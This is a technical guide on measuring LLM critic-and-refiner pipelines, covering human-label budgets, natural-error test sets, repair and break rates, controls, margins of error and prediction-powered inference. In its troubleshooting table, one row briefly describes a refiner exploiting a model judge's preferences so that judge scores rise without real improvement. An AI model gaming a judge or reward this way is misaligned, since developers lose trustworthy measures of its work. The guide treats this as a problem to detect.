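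The first money spent on human data should go to a test set of natural errors. Without one, a developer can't tell when synthetic data has stopped helping, which happened after a few hundred dollars' worth in the experiments by Banerjee and colleagues. A test set also shows whether adding human critiques to the training data helps.

The next expense is finding out which types of error the model makes. An expert can read a sample of failed attempts, sort the errors by type and count them. A few dozen reviews won't reveal every rare type, but the resulting list can improve thousands of synthetic examples. The developer can use it to decide which errors to insert and what to ask a model critic to look for.

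The rest can go to human critiques of difficult cases, such as attempts on which two model critics disagree or for which the refiner's revisions keep failing a check. A developer with enough of these critiques can use them to train a judge for the synthetic ones, as MetaRM and EnGRICH do. With only a few hundred, it is simpler to show the most similar ones to the model that writes the synthetic critiques, as Liu and colleagues did with preference labels.

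The plan below is one possible way to divide a $30,000 budget for a code refiner. The proportions are a judgement and don't come from any of these studies.

| Purpose | Human reviews at $50 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Test set | 300 | $15,000 |
| Finding the types of error | 80 | $4,000 |
| Critiques of difficult cases | 210 | $10,500 |
| 200,000 synthetic critiques | None | $500 |

Some of the 210 critiques, perhaps one in five, should cover randomly chosen attempts, because an attempt that all the model critics misjudge in the same way won't look difficult.

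## Testing the refiner on real errors

The budget above sets aside 300 human reviews for a test set of natural errors. That is enough for 100 attempts if two people mark each attempt and one person checks each revision.

### Building the test set

1. Draw inputs at random from real use. The model whose work the refiner will correct attempts each one once.
2. Set these inputs aside before making any training data. Remove near-copies of them from the training set, and keep them out of the critic's prompt.
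3. Have two people mark the errors in each attempt separately, without seeing the critic's output. A third person settles disagreements, but the developer keeps the original marks.
4. Keep the attempts in which nobody found an error.
5. Run the refiner on every attempt, and have people check the revisions without knowing which system wrote them.

Correct attempts show whether the refiner makes needless changes. If the model is right 95% of the time, 100 random attempts will contain only about five faulty ones. The developer can add faulty attempts from elsewhere, but should then calculate the results for faulty and correct attempts separately and weight them by how often each occurs in the model's real output.

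### What to measure

Suppose 60 of 100 first attempts are right and 40 contain one error each. The critic comments on some of them, and the refiner acts on the comments:

| First attempt | Number | Critic's comments | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 40 | Point to the real error in 24 | 16 right, 24 wrong |
| Right | 60 | Allege an error in 9 | 54 right, 6 wrong |

Accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, although the refiner broke six correct answers. Four rates describe what happened:

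| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 24 / 40 | 60% |
| False alarms | 9 / 60 | 15% |
| Errors repaired | 16 / 40 | 40% |
| Correct answers broken | 6 / 60 | 10% |

A person should check each apparent false alarm, because the critic may have found an error that both annotators missed. A revision of a longer output can fix some parts and break others, so the developer should count both the marked errors it fixed and the new errors it added.

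Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, shows how the last two rates determine the change in accuracy:

change = (1 − A) × repair rate − A × break rate

where A is the accuracy of the first attempts. Here it is 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.10. If the same refiner worked on a model that was already right 90% of the time, the change would be 0.1 × 0.4 − 0.9 × 0.1 = −0.05. At these rates, it stops being useful once the first attempts are 80% correct.

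Zhang's results include a real case of this. Llama 3.1 8B started at 17% accuracy on school maths problems. When it revised its own answers, it repaired 35.0% of the wrong ones and broke 19.1% of the right ones, and its accuracy rose by 25.5 points. Llama 3.1 70B started at 89% on a reading test. It also repaired 35.0% of its wrong answers and broke only 5.4% of the right ones, but its accuracy fell by 1.1 points because far more of its answers were right to begin with.

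The formula weights repairs and breakages equally. If breaking a correct answer is three times as bad as leaving a wrong one, the refiner in the example scores 16 − 3 × 6 = −2, and the developer shouldn't use it.

### ReCrit, training on the same measures

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, turned these outcomes into a training reward. A model answers a science question, receives a comment on its answer, and answers again. The comment may be hostile, neutral or supportive, but the researchers choose its tone at random and it never contains the solution. The model therefore can't learn to change its answer whenever someone objects. The rewards are:

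| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1 |
| Right | Right | +0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1 |

The penalty for staying wrong is small on purpose. When the researchers raised it to 0.4, the model repaired fewer answers and broke more.

Averaged over three tests in chemistry, biology and earth science, a model with 4 billion parameters reached 51.5% accuracy after the comment, compared with 38.2% for the same model without this training. The gain came from repairs, which rose from 0.3% to 19.1%. But the model also broke correct answers on 5.5% of all questions, up from 1.4% before training. Final accuracy alone does not show this increase.

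The researchers added the parts of their method one at a time to a model with 9 billion parameters. All figures are percentages of questions:

| Training | First answer right | Repaired | Broken | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.3 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 45.4 |
| Reward for a right final answer | 44.9 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 45.0 |
| Reward for each kind of change | 45.9 | 7.5 | 3.3 | 50.1 |
| With adjusted weights | 46.1 | 7.3 | 2.2 | 51.2 |
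| With more weight on the second answer | 46.6 | 8.1 | 1.7 | 53.0 |
| With a separate model choosing the final answer | 46.6 | 13.5 | 4.6 | 55.6 |

Rewarding only the final answer increased repairs and breakages by about the same amount, so accuracy hardly changed. The last row is harder to interpret because the separate model also reasons briefly about the question, so some of the extra repairs may come from a third look at the problem. Adding the separate model also nearly tripled the breakages, so a developer who cares most about not breaking correct answers might prefer the version without it.

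### Three controls

A refiner's score means little without knowing what simpler methods would achieve on the same attempts.

| Control | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Leave every attempt unchanged | Whether revising is worthwhile at all |
| Sample a new attempt without any critique | Whether the gain comes from having another try |
| Revise without feedback | Whether the feedback contributes anything |

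Revising an attempt often fails to improve it. Always revising lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task that Zhang examined. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026), experts gave revised answers higher ratings on average, but rated the original best for 18 of 50 questions. They rated revisions based on written expert critiques best for 22, and revisions based only on experts' votes best for 10.

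A developer can use a rule to predict which attempts need revising, but must compare it with always revising and never revising. For one model in Zhang's study, always revising cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while a learned rule raised it to 86.0%. For another model, the rule kept accuracy at 56.1%, when always revising would have given 83.7%. Zhang describes the results for these rules as exploratory.

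*No More Stale Feedback* used the second control to test the critic from its joint training method, ECHO. In WebShop, one of the test environments, the agent has to find and buy a product that matches a description. After a first attempt, the agent made eight more, either with no critique or with a critique added to its instructions. The table shows the average gain in reward points over the first attempt:

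| Environment and stage of training | New attempt, no critique | New attempt with a critique |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop, early | 0.81 | 6.54 |
| WebShop, middle | 0.59 | 5.42 |
| WebShop, late | 0.23 | 7.54 |
| Science experiments, late | 0.34 | 3.78 |

The critiques clearly helped, but two details of the comparison favor the critic. It receives the official score of the first attempt, which shows whether anything went wrong, and is instructed to write "none" if the score is perfect. A critic in ordinary use wouldn't have this information. The control also averages the eight new attempts, and the average of several attempts by the same model should be about as good as the first one. A tougher control would use the official score to keep the best of the eight.

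Revision without feedback can produce most of a gain that appears to come from critiques. Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, had a small Qwen model solve competition maths problems. Taking the most common of eight answers gave 29.4% accuracy. Revising all eight solutions four times before the vote gave 55.6% without critiques and 58.0% with them, so the critiques added only 2.4 points. The full method also made 12 extra model calls for each solution, so a fair resampling control would use the same computing power for new attempts.

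Critiques can matter more on other tasks. In *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026) found that a critic with only 0.6 billion parameters improved average scores on five tasks by about 4 to 11 points over revising without feedback. Giving the refiner a critique of a different attempt, as in the creative-writing test by Kim and colleagues, is a useful extra control because it shows whether the refiner uses the critiques' content.

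### How many items are enough

The 95% margin of error for a rate p measured on n items is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 200 items and a rate of 50%, the margin of error is 7 percentage points. Halving it takes four times as many items. The repair and break rates are less certain, because each is measured on only part of the test set. If 80 of the 200 attempts are wrong, a repair rate of 40% has a margin of 11 points.

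The margin for the change in accuracy is

1.96 × √((r + b − (r − b)²) / n)

where r and b are the shares of all items that the refiner repaired and broke. In the 100-item example, r is 0.16 and b is 0.06, so the improvement is 10 points with a margin of 9. If repairs and breakages were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 6 would still occur by chance about 5% of the time. Testing first attempts and revisions on two different sets of 100 inputs would widen the margin to 13 points, so both should come from the same inputs.

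Test results can also change between runs of the same model. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, ran an untrained model twice on the same 200 maths problems, with settings meant to remove randomness. In the second run, the model appeared to have lost the ability to solve nine problems and gained the ability to solve six others. Most of these changes came from how the server batched requests. With 128 samples per problem instead of one, only one problem changed. Before comparing two versions of a refiner, a developer should therefore run the old version twice and count the differences.

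### Getting more from a few human labels

A model judge could check thousands of revisions cheaply, but its mistakes would distort the result. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced, uses a small set of human labels to measure the judge's average error and subtract it:

estimate = judge's average on the unlabelled items + average of (human label − judge's label) on the labelled items

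Suppose the judge accepts 76% of 2,000 revisions that nobody else has checked. People and the judge both check another 200:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Person accepts | 134 | 6 |
| Person rejects | 22 | 38 |

People accept 70% of these and the judge accepts 78%, which is 8 points too high. The estimate is 76 − 8 = 68%.

*PPI++* (2023) adds a weight, λ, for how much to rely on the judge:

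estimate = H + λ × (J_unlabelled − J_labelled)

H is the human average and the two J terms are the judge's averages. With λ = 0 the judge has no influence, and λ = 1 gives the original method. The judge's bias cancels because it affects both J terms equally. The best λ depends on how closely the judge's labels follow the human ones, and here it is about 0.66:

| Method | Estimate | Margin of error |
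|---|---|---|
| People only, 200 items | 70.0% | 6.4 points |
| Judge only, 2,000 items | 76.0% | 1.9 points |
| Combined, λ = 1 | 68.0% | 5.4 points |
| Combined, λ = 0.66 | 68.7% | 5.0 points |

The result from the judge alone looks the most precise but is probably the least accurate. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, found the same problem with one model used to judge translations. The model's 95% intervals contained the true difference between two systems only about 30% of the time. Combining its judgments with human labels raised that rate to close to 95% and gave narrower intervals than human labels alone.

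The share of human labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. In the example it is 0.43, and the 200 human labels give about as much precision as 330 would without the judge. A poor judge saves almost no labels and can even make the estimate less precise. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), a study of judges for workplace tasks, the squared correlation was at most 0.085, and the intervals from combining both sets of labels were wider than those from human labels alone. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) also found that the standard formulas became noticeably inaccurate with fewer than 20 human labels.

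The labelled items have to be a random sample of the same revisions, because using only the difficult cases that are useful for training would give a misleading correction.

A developer who wants to measure improvement also needs human labels for both the first attempts and the revisions, because the judge may treat them differently. It might, for example, miss errors in a revision because the text is more polished. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compares two models on biology questions. One was 4.8 points more accurate than the other, but a judge rated it 12.7 points worse. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates changed the estimate to 33.0 points worse. Correcting each model's scores with its own error rates changed it to 14.9 points better, which is the right direction but much too large. The judge was so poor at assessing one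 of the models that no correction worked well. For a refiner, the simplest approach is to apply the formula to the change in each item's score, as Gao and colleagues do for pairs of translations.

### When annotators disagree

Adding test items reduces random variation in the results, but it doesn't help annotators agree on what counts as an error. In *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), four researchers rated critiques of experiment designs, and their agreement was still low after two rounds of practice. For critiques of structural errors, agreement beyond chance reached 0.48 in the third round and 0.77 in the fourth. Annotators should also practise over several rounds, using attempts outside the test set.

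Inconsistent marking also creates false repairs and breakages. Suppose an annotator judges 10% of texts wrongly, at random, and the refiner changes nothing. If the annotator marks the first attempts and the identical revisions separately, 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of items will seem to change from right to wrong and another 9% from wrong to right. If 60% of the attempts are correct, the refiner will appear to break about 16% of those marked correct. The developer can avoid most of this by carrying over the marks on unchanged text and showing annotators only the changes and anything that depends on them.

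It also helps to calculate the results twice, once with each annotator's original marks. If refiner A scores better with one set of marks and refiner B with the other, the test can't show which is better.

### Signs of trouble

Either the critic or the refiner may cause a low repair rate. To find out which, the developer can replace the critic's feedback with the human marks. If the refiner still fails, a better critic won't help much. In one test by Yang and colleagues, on making programs faster, changing the refiner's size moved the score by up to 50 points, compared with only 4 for changing the critic's size.

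| Result | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| High scores on inserted errors, low scores on natural ones | The inserted errors are in places where the model seldom fails, or contain clues | Add a few natural errors to the training data, and insert errors at difficult steps |
| Few repairs, few breakages and many unchanged outputs | The refiner has learned to copy, like the HelpSteer3 edit model | Reward repairs, and reduce the share of correct attempts in training |
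| Repairs and breakages rise together | Training rewards only the final answer | Reward each kind of change separately, as in ReCrit |
| New attempts without a critique do just as well | The gain comes from trying again | Resample instead, or improve the critic |
| Mismatched critiques work as well as the right ones | The refiner ignores the feedback | Train on specific critiques, and reward the refiner for following them |
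| The model judge's scores rise but people's ratings don't | The refiner exploits the judge's preferences | Stop training earlier, and collect new human labels |
| Good at choosing the best of eight answers, poor at finding the wrong step | The step labels measure the chance of success | Keep only labels that a model judge confirms |
| Good with simulated clicks, worse with real users | The simulated clicks are too regular | Vary them, and test on recorded clicks |
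| Results get worse after the main model changes | The training errors are out of date | Collect new attempts and mark a new sample |

Each time the developer uses the test to choose a remedy, the refiner becomes a little more fitted to the test items. With 200 marked items, it is worth keeping 100 unused until the final version is ready.
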